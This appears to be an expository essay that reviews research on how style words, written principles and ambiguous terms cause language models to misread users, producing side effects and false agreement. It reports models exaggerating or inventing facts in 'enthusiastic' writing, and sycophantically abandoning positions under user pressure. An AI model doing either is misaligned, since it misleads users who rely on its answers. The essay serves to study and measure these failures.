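The method starts with a plain request, such as "write an article about cats". The researchers add a word, giving "write an enthusiastic article about cats", and record what the model writes. They then return to the plain request and calculate how to change it, inside the model, so that the enthusiastic article becomes more probable. The model represents each token of the request as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the calculation is:

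*v*(*w*) = ∇ₑ log *p*(*o* | *x*)

Here *w* is the added word, *x* is the plain request, and *o* is the text the model wrote when the request included *w*. The term *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability that the model would write the same text without the word. ∇ₑ is the gradient with respect to *e*, the embedding of one token in the plain request. The gradient is a list with one number for each number in *e*, giving how fast the logarithm of the probability would change as that number increased. Together, these rates give the direction in which a small change to *e* would most increase the probability of the enthusiastic text. The calculation doesn't use a definition of "enthusiastic".

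Jones and colleagues averaged these lists over 100 requests for the model to edit its answers to ethical questions. They then compared words by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the list for "witty" were (3, 4) and the list for "insulting" were (4, 3), the similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5), or 0.96. The researchers counted two words as similar only if their similarity was at least 0.98 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, or at least 0.93 for Mistral 7B, the other model they tested.

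This produces a kind of thesaurus of words that have similar effects on the model's writing. The researchers built a second thesaurus of what people expect. They asked workers, for example, whether someone who edits an email to make it more professional should expect it to become more disrespectful. Three workers from a pool of ten judged each pair of words, and the researchers kept only unanimous answers. To save money, they asked only about the 1,260 pairs that were clearly similar or clearly opposed in the model's thesaurus. They also made a cheaper version by having GPT-4 predict what a smart person would expect.

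The two thesauruses can differ in two ways. An unexpected side effect occurs when the model treats two words as similar but people don't expect them to go together, as when a request for "light-hearted" text produces insults. An inadequate update occurs when people expect two words to go together but the model treats them as opposed, as when a request for a "thorough" report doesn't make it more "detailed".

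### What the clashes predicted

A clash is only a prediction, so Jones and colleagues tested samples of these clashes on new requests. For each pair of words, the model produced 100 texts with the first word in its instructions and 100 without it. GPT-4 then chose which of each two matching texts better fitted the second word. In one task, the model edited its own answers to ethical questions. In the other, it wrote something a user asked for, such as a blog post, a report or a letter.

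When users asked Llama 3 for "enthusiastic" writing, GPT-4 judged the result more "dishonest" than the plain version in 97 percent of tests. When Llama 3 edited its answers to be "humorous", GPT-4 judged them more "demeaning" in 100 percent of tests (99 percent in the detailed results).

The researchers also tested random pairs that people, or GPT-4, did not expect to go together, as a baseline to check that the model's thesaurus was useful. The table gives the share of side effects that appeared in more than about 90 percent of tests on Llama 3. Each figure comes from about 30 pairs.

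| Task | Who supplied the expectations | Pairs the method found | Baseline pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers | GPT-4 | 23% | 0% |
| Editing answers | People | 57% | 7% |
| Following a user's instruction | GPT-4 | 40% | 7% |
| Following a user's instruction | People | 57% | 10% |

The paper's introduction lists the 23 percent and the zero under users' instructions, but the full results list them under editing. The method clearly finds strong side effects more often than guessing does. It was much less successful with inadequate updates. For users' instructions to Llama 3, every inadequate update it found appeared in less than 70 percent of tests, and the version based on people's expectations found only three to test.

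### Whether "enthusiastic" really meant "dishonest"

GPT-4 only had to decide which of two articles was more dishonest, so a slight exaggeration in each enthusiastic article could produce the 97 percent figure. It doesn't mean that 97 of 100 enthusiastic articles contained lies.

In one printed example, Llama 3 wrote a plain article and an enthusiastic one about the James Webb Space Telescope. In the enthusiastic article, it wrote that the telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars and called this a major breakthrough in the search for life. This would mislead readers, because astronomers have known about that water vapour since the 1960s. The plain article also exaggerated, though less, by describing the telescope's data as "rewriting the textbooks".

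GPT-4 relied on its own understanding of "dishonest" and may have treated exclamation marks and superlatives as signs of dishonesty without checking any facts. Judges can disagree even about simpler traits. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a Claude model and a Gemini model scored the same chatbots on 40 traits, and their scores agreed in direction only 78 percent of the time. For one OpenAI model, Claude's score for "makes more confident statements" was clearly positive and Gemini's was slightly negative.

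Jones and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 200 examples from two pairs of words. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 84 percent of the time, while individual annotators agreed with that majority 91 percent of the time. People confirmed the predicted side effect in 97 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 86 percent, so GPT-4 probably did not invent the effects in general. However, the sample question they print is about which text is more "unpleasant". People can judge that from tone alone, but they need to know the facts to judge "dishonest" properly.

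The evidence about what people expect is weaker. Workers had instructions to mark a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, for example by making it insulting or hateful. A worker who knew that jokes often offend people would still have had to mark "offensive" as an unexpected result of "humorous". The workers also read definitions of the words written by Llama 3 8B, one of the two models under test. The pair "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" comes from the list based on GPT-4's expectations, so GPT-4 judged both that the side effect was unexpected and that it had occurred.

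Some of the side effects are unsurprising. Among the strongest on GPT-4's lists are that "brief" writing was more "terse" and that "playful" edits were more "whimsical". On the list based on people's expectations, 17 side effects of users' instructions to Llama 3 reached 90 percent, and 11 of those came from two words, "humorous" and "quirky". The topics were often serious, such as cryptocurrency regulation or privacy, and many readers would find a quirky report on them obnoxious whether a person or a model wrote it.

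Jones and colleagues did not compare the model with human writers. They could have paid people to write the same articles with and without the word "enthusiastic", then given both versions to the same judge. If GPT-4 had also rated the enthusiastic human articles more dishonest in 97 percent of cases, we would learn something about enthusiastic writing, or about GPT-4, but very little about Llama 3. The writers would need the model's full instruction, which was to make the article "maximally enthusiastic", and a copywriter with that brief would probably exaggerate too. Llama 3 may still exaggerate more than people would. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared emotional writing by people and by six models, and found that the models often relied on exaggerated stylistic cues, but it did not test whether they exaggerated the facts.

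A side effect can be real even if the user and the assistant mean the same thing by "enthusiastic." The user who sent the email thought it was enthusiastic, and so would most readers. He and the assistant may apply the word to exactly the same emails, and he may have assumed that the assistant would also be truthful. But if the assistant treats an enthusiastic email as one that may stretch the facts, they mean different things by the word. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Jones and colleagues say that they measure whether models do what people expect without asking why. In either case, the user can ask for an enthusiastic email that makes no claims beyond the ones he supplied.

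### Newer models

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small, outdated models, so their behavior may not carry over to current assistants. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested eight mostly newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They took 13 common style words from 125 research papers on chatbots and gave each model instructions such as "Please be friendly in your response." They kept the styled and neutral replies about the same length, and an open model from OpenAI judged which reply showed more of each quality.

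In everyday conversation, the main side effect for six of the eight models was that "friendly" replies seemed less "professional". For the larger Gemma 4 model, the judge found the friendly reply more professional than the neutral one in 16 percent of comparisons. When the researchers asked for "friendly but professional" replies, the figure rose to 61 percent. Where a style word had strengthened a second quality instead, they told the model not to show that quality. Across all the models, these added instructions moved the second quality an average of 28.5 percentage points in the intended direction, but weakened the quality first asked for by 13.5 points.

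So style words still have effects that the user didn't ask for, although these are much milder than dishonesty, which Cho and colleagues did not test. They also didn't ask people what effects they expected. They counted a side effect as surprising if it contradicted how similar the two words were in another model's embeddings, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show a conflict with what users want. Users may already expect some of these effects, since a person who tries to sound friendly may also sound less professional.

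A word that works well with one assistant may not work as well with another. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) added adjectives to exam questions and measured how they changed five models' accuracy. Knowing which adjectives had the most effect on one developer's models was almost no help in predicting which would affect another's. "Academic" was among the most helpful words for OpenAI's o3 and the most harmful for its smaller GPT-4o mini, though it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

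### The words in developers' principles

Developers also use instructions made of such words to train models, so the effects can last longer. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, such as being helpful and harmless. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training makes answers like it more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) grants that simply telling models to be good or fair has worked remarkably well, but objects that nobody can predict from a word like "just" what a model will do in a new situation.

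Jones and colleagues designed their editing task to resemble the rewriting step, and took 27 of their phrases from principles Anthropic had published for Claude. When Mistral 7B edited answers to promote the "value of freedom", GPT-4 judged them more "manipulative" in 85 percent of tests. The method also predicted that promoting the "value of equality" would make answers more "unethical", but this happened in only 9 percent of tests. The questions invited one-sided answers by asking, for example, why it is okay for a company to use prison labour. The researchers didn't test Claude.

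A more direct test is to give several models the same principle and see whether they apply it the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's principles. They asked five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, whether the chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 percent for two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

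Requiring all five models to agree is a demanding standard. If each model independently departed from a common reading in 13 percent of conversations, all five would agree in only about half (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). For the models to disagree in 85 percent of conversations, each would have to depart from the common reading in about a third.

Many of the disagreements may also have little to do with what "equality" means. Anthropic's original principles were written for choosing the better of two answers, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements, such as that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula. One model may label the reply a violation because it never mentions equality, while another labels it compliant because nothing in it conflicts with equality. Both models could be using the same definition of equality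 and differ only in how they treat an irrelevant rule.

The researchers' attempts to improve the rules support this explanation. They had one model judge conversations under twelve ways of reading a rule, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. If one of the twelve verdicts differed in every conversation, the score would be about 0.41. The rule that a response must "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights scored 0.345. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" lowered the score to 0.096, probably because a reply about a spreadsheet clearly infringes nobody's privacy.

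Rewording a rule can also produce agreement by weakening it. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a response that says nothing against torture could break the original rule and satisfy the new one. He et al. acknowledge that making models' verdicts more consistent doesn't guarantee that the verdicts match what the rule's author intended.

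In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a much more detailed document, OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. They gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether each of 5,000 replies by OpenAI models complied. Claude judged 48 percent of the replies non-compliant, o3 36 percent and Gemini 37 percent. On average, two of the judges agreed 72 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent if they had flagged replies at random at those rates. Fleiss's kappa, the standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.42, which means the judges achieved about 42 percent of the possible improvement over chance.

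In one case, o3 and Claude disagreed about whether a chatbot's reply was factual. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 judged that the reply complied because everything in it was true, while Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both judges could accept that "the assistant must be factual" and still understand the requirement differently. A developer who used one of them to grade training answers would teach the model that judge's interpretation. Judges probably disagree less often in ordinary use, since Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force a choice between competing values.

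Some disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each one. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same principles and had them choose which of two answers each principle favoured. Two different models disagreed about 27 percent of the time, and a single model asked again changed its own choice about 19 percent of the time. Inconsistency therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, and differences in how models read the principles account for a smaller part. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat test, so inconsistency may explain some of their disagreements too.

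None of these three studies had people judge the same cases as the models, so they can't show whether models disagree about principles more than people do. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) offers a partial comparison, using pairs of answers where the principles all favoured the same answer. Two small chat models preferred the other answer more than half the time. Models trained to predict human ratings went against the principles about as often as the human raters did.

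*Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes adding to the principles human decisions about particular cases from many contexts and cultures. Disagreements between model judges could help developers choose those cases. For example, OpenAI could decide whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is factual, and publish the answer next to the rule.

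## Whether assistants check what a user means

OpenAI can publish a ruling on science curricula, but no developer can settle in advance what every user means by "active". The assistant in the ten-customer example could have asked whether the user meant customers who had bought something or customers who had logged in, and he could have answered in a few seconds. Researchers can check how often assistants ask such questions because some users have allowed their conversations to be published.

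### How often assistants ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared three collections of English conversations. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users let researchers publish in return for free access. The second collection comes from Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, one person plays the assistant and helps another with set tasks. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label what each turn did to establish understanding, and its labels matched their own fairly well on a small sample.

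The chatbots clarified something in 2 percent of their turns, and their users in 6 percent. Shaikh and colleagues conclude from this that language models are a third as likely as humans to start a clarification. But users have a different role from assistants, and the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns.

The assistant's role explains other differences less easily. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. Users reworded or corrected their requests in up to 23 percent of their turns with chatbots and 7 percent with people. The human assistants had narrower tasks, so they may have had less to misunderstand.

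Users who had just corrected or reworded something were more likely to do so again on the next turn. In WildChat, 12 percent of users' first reactions were corrections or rewordings. After one such turn, the chance that the next would be another rose to 30 percent. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 percent. Early success also predicted later success. These figures don't show that the first misunderstanding caused the second, because a vague request or a task beyond the chatbot's abilities would produce both.

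WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and newer models do ask questions, at least during long tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions on simulated office work. One question was "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" A company's fiscal first quarter may not start in January, so this question could prevent a false agreement about "Q1".

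### Failures that draw no complaint

Users don't always complain when an assistant misreads them, so counting complaints would miss some misreadings. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) searched 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for failures that users had not objected to. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a summary of the tags, not the conversation, and judged whether the exchange had failed and whether the user had reacted.

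It classified 62,557 conversations, or 63 percent, as failures. In 79 percent of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12 percent the user reacted, and in the remaining 9 percent the user caught some problems and missed others. Potts and Sudhof sorted the unnoticed failures into eight patterns, and one conversation could fit several:

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without complaining |
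| Silent mismatch | The assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, and neither of them mentions it |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with confidence, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting the assistant, which keeps producing much the same output |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant contradicts what it said earlier without admitting it |
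| Partial recovery | One of them spots an error, but they only partly fix it |
| Mystery failure | The conversation fails for no identifiable reason |

Of these patterns, the silent mismatch is the closest to false agreement. It was among the three most common, all of which occurred more often than open complaints from users, so it appeared in more than 7,632 conversations, or at least one failure in eight. It was especially associated with creative writing. Open complaints were most associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

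The 79 percent figure should be heavily discounted because in 63 percent of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the record could not contain a complaint about the reply. In longer conversations, 50 percent of failures drew no complaint. A walkaway is also hard to tell from a success, since a user who got what he wanted may leave just as abruptly.

The labels are uncertain because Potts and Sudhof report how often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other, but give no comparable check against people. On the silent mismatch, the two models' kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.73 when both read the summary of tags and 0.50 when both read the conversations. Potts and Sudhof preferred the summaries because agreement was higher, but two annotators who read the same summary will tend to agree even where it is wrong.

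Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because there was no user to react. For Sonnet, the share of replies tagged as answering without clarifying fell from 39.5 to 21.7 percent, and the share tagged as making a silent assumption fell from 15.8 to 10.0 percent. Agreement between the models that assigned these two tags was very low, with kappas of about 0.2.

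The silent mismatch also covers much more than words taken in different senses, since an assistant can understand every word and still misjudge the user's goal. But the count probably misses false agreements that leave no sign in the record. An annotator reading the ten-customer conversation would see a question and an answer about active customers, with no sign that the user was thinking of purchases, and would probably mark the exchange as a success.

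### Names for baskets

An experimenter who knows what each side is referring to can detect such failures. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic task in which one partner, the director, describes a series of objects so that the other, the matcher, can put them in the same order. The objects were twelve baskets with no standard names, and the matcher also had four extra baskets as decoys. The partners typed freely to each other and went through the same baskets four times, in a new order each time. Some partners were people and some were GPT-5.2, which can interpret pictures.

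| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Correct in first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | Rose to over 90% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four groups | No improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | Fell by about 15 points a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% |

Human pairs settled on short names. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and were calling it the "scary rodent" by the third. Another director could refer to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". Such names are local definitions, since they identify a basket only for the two people who agreed on them.

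The mixed pairs did not settle on shared names. When GPT-5.2 directed, it kept adding new words to its descriptions, even of baskets that its partner had already identified correctly. When a person directed, their descriptions became shorter, but GPT-5.2 brought back terms from earlier rounds. These pairs also needed far more words and turns than any others. Some human matchers asked GPT-5.2 clarifying questions at first and then seemed to give up.

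GPT-5.2 often gave what looked like excellent evidence of understanding. Human matchers usually typed "got it", while in pairs where both partners were GPT-5.2, the matcher typically repeated the whole description, for example saying it had placed "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". Clark observed that between people, repeating something is stronger evidence of understanding than nodding. Here, though, the pairs who said "got it" became more accurate, while those who repeated everything became less accurate. Sometimes GPT-5.2 asked for confirmation, received a suitable answer and still chose the wrong basket.

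Part of the fall in accuracy came from GPT-5.2 sometimes describing the baskets in the wrong order, which was unrelated to names. The researchers had also turned off its reasoning to make it reply quickly. In a few extra runs with reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 models placed 92 to 100 percent of the baskets correctly in the last round. Zeng and colleagues did not test reasoning models with human partners, so the low accuracy of mixed pairs may not apply to reasoning models. The evidence for the failure to settle on names is stronger. Zeng and colleagues cite another experiment, with abstract shapes, in which human pairs and model pairs both improved over 50 rounds but mixed pairs did poorly.

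### How a false agreement could get through a conversation

In *Dialogue is the Plan*, İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) describe an exchange between two programs arranging a meeting. The first writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the second replies "Confirmed". Each wrongly assumes that they are in the same time zone. İnan and colleagues use this example to illustrate an argument about how to design such programs. They did not run an experiment or estimate how often this kind of misunderstanding happens.

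The same thing could happen between a user and an assistant in five steps, with different amounts of evidence for each:

| Step | In the ten-customer example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks a reading without asking | It takes "active" to mean "logged in" | Good for older chatbots, weaker for new ones |
| It answers fluently without stating the reading | It doesn't mention logins | Weak, from tags that annotators often disputed |
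| It repeats the user's word | "Yes, most of your customers are active" | Good that models repeat and acknowledge, even when they are wrong |
| The user takes the repetition as proof of understanding | He thinks it checked purchases | Mixed |
| The user moves on without checking | He plans around healthy sales | Good that many failures draw no complaint |

None of these studies followed one misunderstood word through all five steps. The fourth step is the least certain, and the whole account depends on it, because a user who gave the repetition no weight might ask what the assistant had counted.

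Small studies of how people judge chatbots conflict on this step. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), which covered only fifteen sessions, people interviewed by a chatbot mentioned its paraphrases of their answers as a sign that it was listening. One liked that it would "just repeat it in different ways". They found bare acknowledgements, such as "wow, that's interesting", hollow. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), by contrast, participants credited chatbots with understanding when the replies went beyond repeating their own words. Users may therefore be less impressed by repetition of their own words than the account assumes. However, both studies concern conversations about people's experiences, and a user who wants a sales figure may not think about the wording at all.

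There is better evidence that people can feel understood when they have not been. *PAIR* (2026) describes a program that estimates a user's emotions during a conversation, and that asks questions and acknowledges feelings before giving advice. Users rated its understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but their ratings were only weakly related to the accuracy of its estimates. They never saw the estimates, so they could judge only from the conversation. Someone who can't see which customers an assistant has counted has to judge the same way.

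### When a question lowers the user's guard

A question from the assistant would break the chain at the first step, but it can strengthen the fourth and fifth. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. An assistant recommended a plan for each decision, and for half the participants it first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw one plan that met all the written requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

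In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it or have someone else do it. A faulty plan would fit the answer but include a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
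| Accepted faulty plans unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better. Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because their plans matched their stated preferences, while the other group's plans followed preferences that a program had picked at random. Someone in the other group might have rejected a faulty plan only because it suggested the wrong kind of installation. Participants who had answered questions pointed out the error in 30 percent of faulty plans, compared with 38 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

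Participants who answered the assistant's questions pointed out the error in 37 percent of plans when it concerned a topic the assistant had not asked about, but in only 23 percent when the assistant had asked about that topic. Being asked about a topic, such as installation, seems to have made people less careful about checking it. These participants could still see on the screen the requirements that the errors broke. A user whose assistant has silently misread a word has no such list, and would probably notice the mistake even less often.

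A clarifying question protects the user only against the misunderstanding it addresses. If the assistant asks the user with ten customers which month he is interested in, he may conclude that it has understood the rest of his request, including the word "active".

### Meanings that move during a conversation

So far each side has kept its own meaning throughout the conversation. But a conversation might change what one side means, which could remove a difference or create one.

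In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested whether people move toward a chatbot's definition. Twenty participants planned a "good activity" for a friend's last day in San Francisco. A scripted chatbot suggested that a good activity is a thrilling one, and 15 of them agreed. It then told them that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery was offering a class, which was "not a thrilling activity". Twelve of the 15 chose the class. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as a shift in what the participants meant by "good".

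The participants may not have changed their meaning. Someone who always took a "good activity" to be one the friend would enjoy could accept "thrilling" as a guess and drop it after learning that the friend likes baking. That person has learned something about the friend, as Burge's patient learned something about arthritis. Habibi and colleagues allow for this when they write that participants shifted the meaning "or maybe their interpretation". They also had no comparison group that heard about the baking from a person or a note, and the shift they found was away from the chatbot's first definition.

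The second task suggests that people resist a definition they dislike. The chatbot proposed that a memorable party is a crowded one, and all 20 participants disagreed. When it added that the family member they were planning for preferred small gatherings, 16 took this into account, but nine had already defined a memorable party as one with few or close guests. In a follow-up study, 16 other people talked freely with a language model about the same two words. Of the 11 who completed the final survey, four felt that the model had not kept to their meaning. Some called its repeated suggestions "forcing" or "assertive". The two studies show that people revise what they say about "good" during a conversation, but they are weak evidence that a chatbot changes what people mean by the word.

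A model could also move toward the user's position through sycophancy, a tendency to go along with a user's views or wording even when the merits don't support them. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that when a model adapts to a user by talking about "fairness" too, the shared word doesn't establish a shared meaning. They draw on Wittgenstein's idea that a word can work differently in different activities. Suppose an assistant suggests paying bonuses by results, a manager replies that only equal bonuses are fair, and the assistant gives in and agrees that fairness matters most. If he then asks for a "fair" bonus scheme and the assistant ties bonuses to sales, it is using his word with a different meaning.

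Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small test of how models respond to pressure. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim, gets a reply and then insists without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view 73 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 81 percent of the time on a subset of 100 conversations. Outside annotators judged that only 18 percent of Claude's changes of position were based on a new reason. Under the rubric, they had to label doubtful cases as giving in, so the 18 percent figure may be too low.

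The test measured whether models changed their position, so it can't show what they meant by "fairness" before or after. Sycophancy produces false agreement only when the model keeps applying the word in its own way. A model that gives in might instead adopt the user's meaning, in which case they do agree, however poor the model's reasons. Or it might accept a sentence that is false under both its own definition and the user's. For example, if the assistant's records showed only two customers logging in and it still told the user that most were active, it would be flattering him, and clarifying the definition would not help.

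Sycophancy could make false agreement more common by suppressing objections that would show that the user and the model mean different things. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite findings that human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and developers train models on such ratings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats with people who had become caught up in delusional conversations. In those chats, 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages contained a summary that reflected the user's own statements back, which the researchers classed as sycophantic. These were extreme cases, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

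### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about every ambiguous word would be tiresome, because almost any request contains several and most have an obvious reading. Someone who asks for the capital of Spain doesn't need to be asked whether "capital" means a city or money. İnan and colleagues want programs to ask more, but they also point out that people have good reason to leave things vague, since it saves effort and they can usually clear up a misunderstanding easily when one appears.

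*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula from decision theory. The value of a question is the result the assistant can expect from acting as well as it can after hearing the answer, minus the result it can expect from acting now.

Suppose the user asks for a list of his active customers so that he can send them vouchers. The right list is worth £20 to him and the wrong one nothing. If the assistant is 80 percent sure that "active" means "bought something", acting on that reading immediately is worth 0.8 × £20, or £16. Asking first guarantees the right list, so the question is worth £4. If the assistant is 98 percent sure, the question is worth only 40p, which may be less than the bother of answering it. If both readings would produce the same list, the question is worth nothing, however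 unsure the assistant is.

False agreement is hard to prevent by asking because the formula uses the assistant's own probabilities. If the assistant is 98 percent sure of the *wrong* reading, it will calculate that the question is worth 40p and send the vouchers. Models are often as confident when they misread a familiar word as when they read it correctly, so the assistant may not ask in the cases where a question would help most.

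Models also seem to adjust little to the penalty for asking a question. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), three small models could consult an expert but were charged points for doing so. When the penalty was so large that every request meant a net loss, one of them, Qwen3-4B, still asked for help on 58 percent of the questions in one test. Raising the penalty to that level lowered the three models' rates of asking by at most 2.1 percentage points, whereas a sensible policy would have lowered them by at least 14.5. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that diagnose a robot's failures. A single question raised their accuracy to between 70 and 81 percent, but no model asked less as the penalty for asking rose, and one asked every time.

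Assistants that ask more questions don't always do better work. In the office tasks from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude, and its questions were more specific, but it successfully completed only 3 percent of its sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the questions lowered GPT-5.2's success rate.

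When a user asks for a figure, the assistant can state what it counted in its answer, so it doesn't have to choose between asking what the user meant and guessing. That explanation comes too late if the assistant has already sent out vouchers, so a question is more likely to be worth asking before it sends them.

### Teaching models when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues built a test of whether models can tell the two kinds of request apart. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's first message alone, whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up. They then selected 1,740 real requests from those it predicted correctly and with the most confidence. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a question, and others for a follow-up or a plain answer.

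The older models that Shaikh and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled an average of 23 percent of requests properly. They did so for 96 percent of the clear requests but only 2 percent of the rest. About a quarter of the requests were clear, so a program that never asked anything would have scored about 25 percent. The researchers then used a prediction model to decide when to add an instruction to ask or follow up. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54 percent.

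The low scores partly reflect a debatable standard. One request that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people who type that would prefer a list of causes to a question. The improvement is also easier to achieve than it looks, because similar prediction models selected the test requests and determined when Llama should ask. Still, it suggests that a model that rarely asks for clarification may be able to do so when another system prompts it to.

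Pranav M R and colleagues instead trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Training rewarded it according to how many missing details it recovered. The researchers could score this exactly because they had removed the details themselves.

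When allowed one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28 percent of the details and the trained model recovered 78 percent. Without questions, both recovered about 14 percent, so the training improved the model's questions and not its guesses. The trained model's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer, which makes each exchange more work for the user.

The improvement also held with human users. In 456 sessions, 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered the model's questions for as long as they wished. With the trained model, they got closer matches after fewer questions and in less time.

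The training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop. When the trained models could decide whether to ask another question, they generally asked too few, and the share of missing details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. In the sessions with people, the model kept offering questions, up to a limit of 15, until the participant chose to stop. So the results with people concern which questions to ask, not whether to ask. The missing information also consisted of details left out of the request. A model may notice more easily that nobody has mentioned the colour of a car than that "active" has a second meaning.

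*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method with two separate rewards, one that encourages the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and one that depends on how much the answer helps. Without either reward, the model asked for clarification on only 9 percent of the ambiguous requests and 3.5 percent of the clear ones. Removing just the first reward made it ask much less often about ambiguous requests and roughly doubled the share of its questions that failed. In some failures, the model wrote a question and then answered it without waiting for the user. In others, it only restated the request, which may sound like a check but gives the user nothing to answer.

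## Finding hidden disagreement by asking each side the same question

Colleagues, like assistants, can agree to a request without checking what it means. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) imagine a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees, and both leave the conversation content. The lead means the original Torch, an old machine-learning library for the programming language Lua, because a client still uses it. The engineer spends a week preparing for PyTorch, its modern successor, before they discover the problem. This is a false agreement because the lead would never have told the engineer to learn PyTorch for this job.

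Asking the two whether they disagree won't catch the mistake earlier. If they knew that they disagreed, they would already have said so, and since they don't know, they will honestly answer "no". The transcript doesn't help either, because it contains no objection, hesitation or correction.

Researchers can sometimes get around this by finding out separately what each person meant. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) does so for recorded conversations in which two people plan a route using slightly different maps. For each phrase that refers to something, the annotation records what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. The same method wouldn't work for the lead and the engineer, because they have no maps to compare.

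### Separate answers

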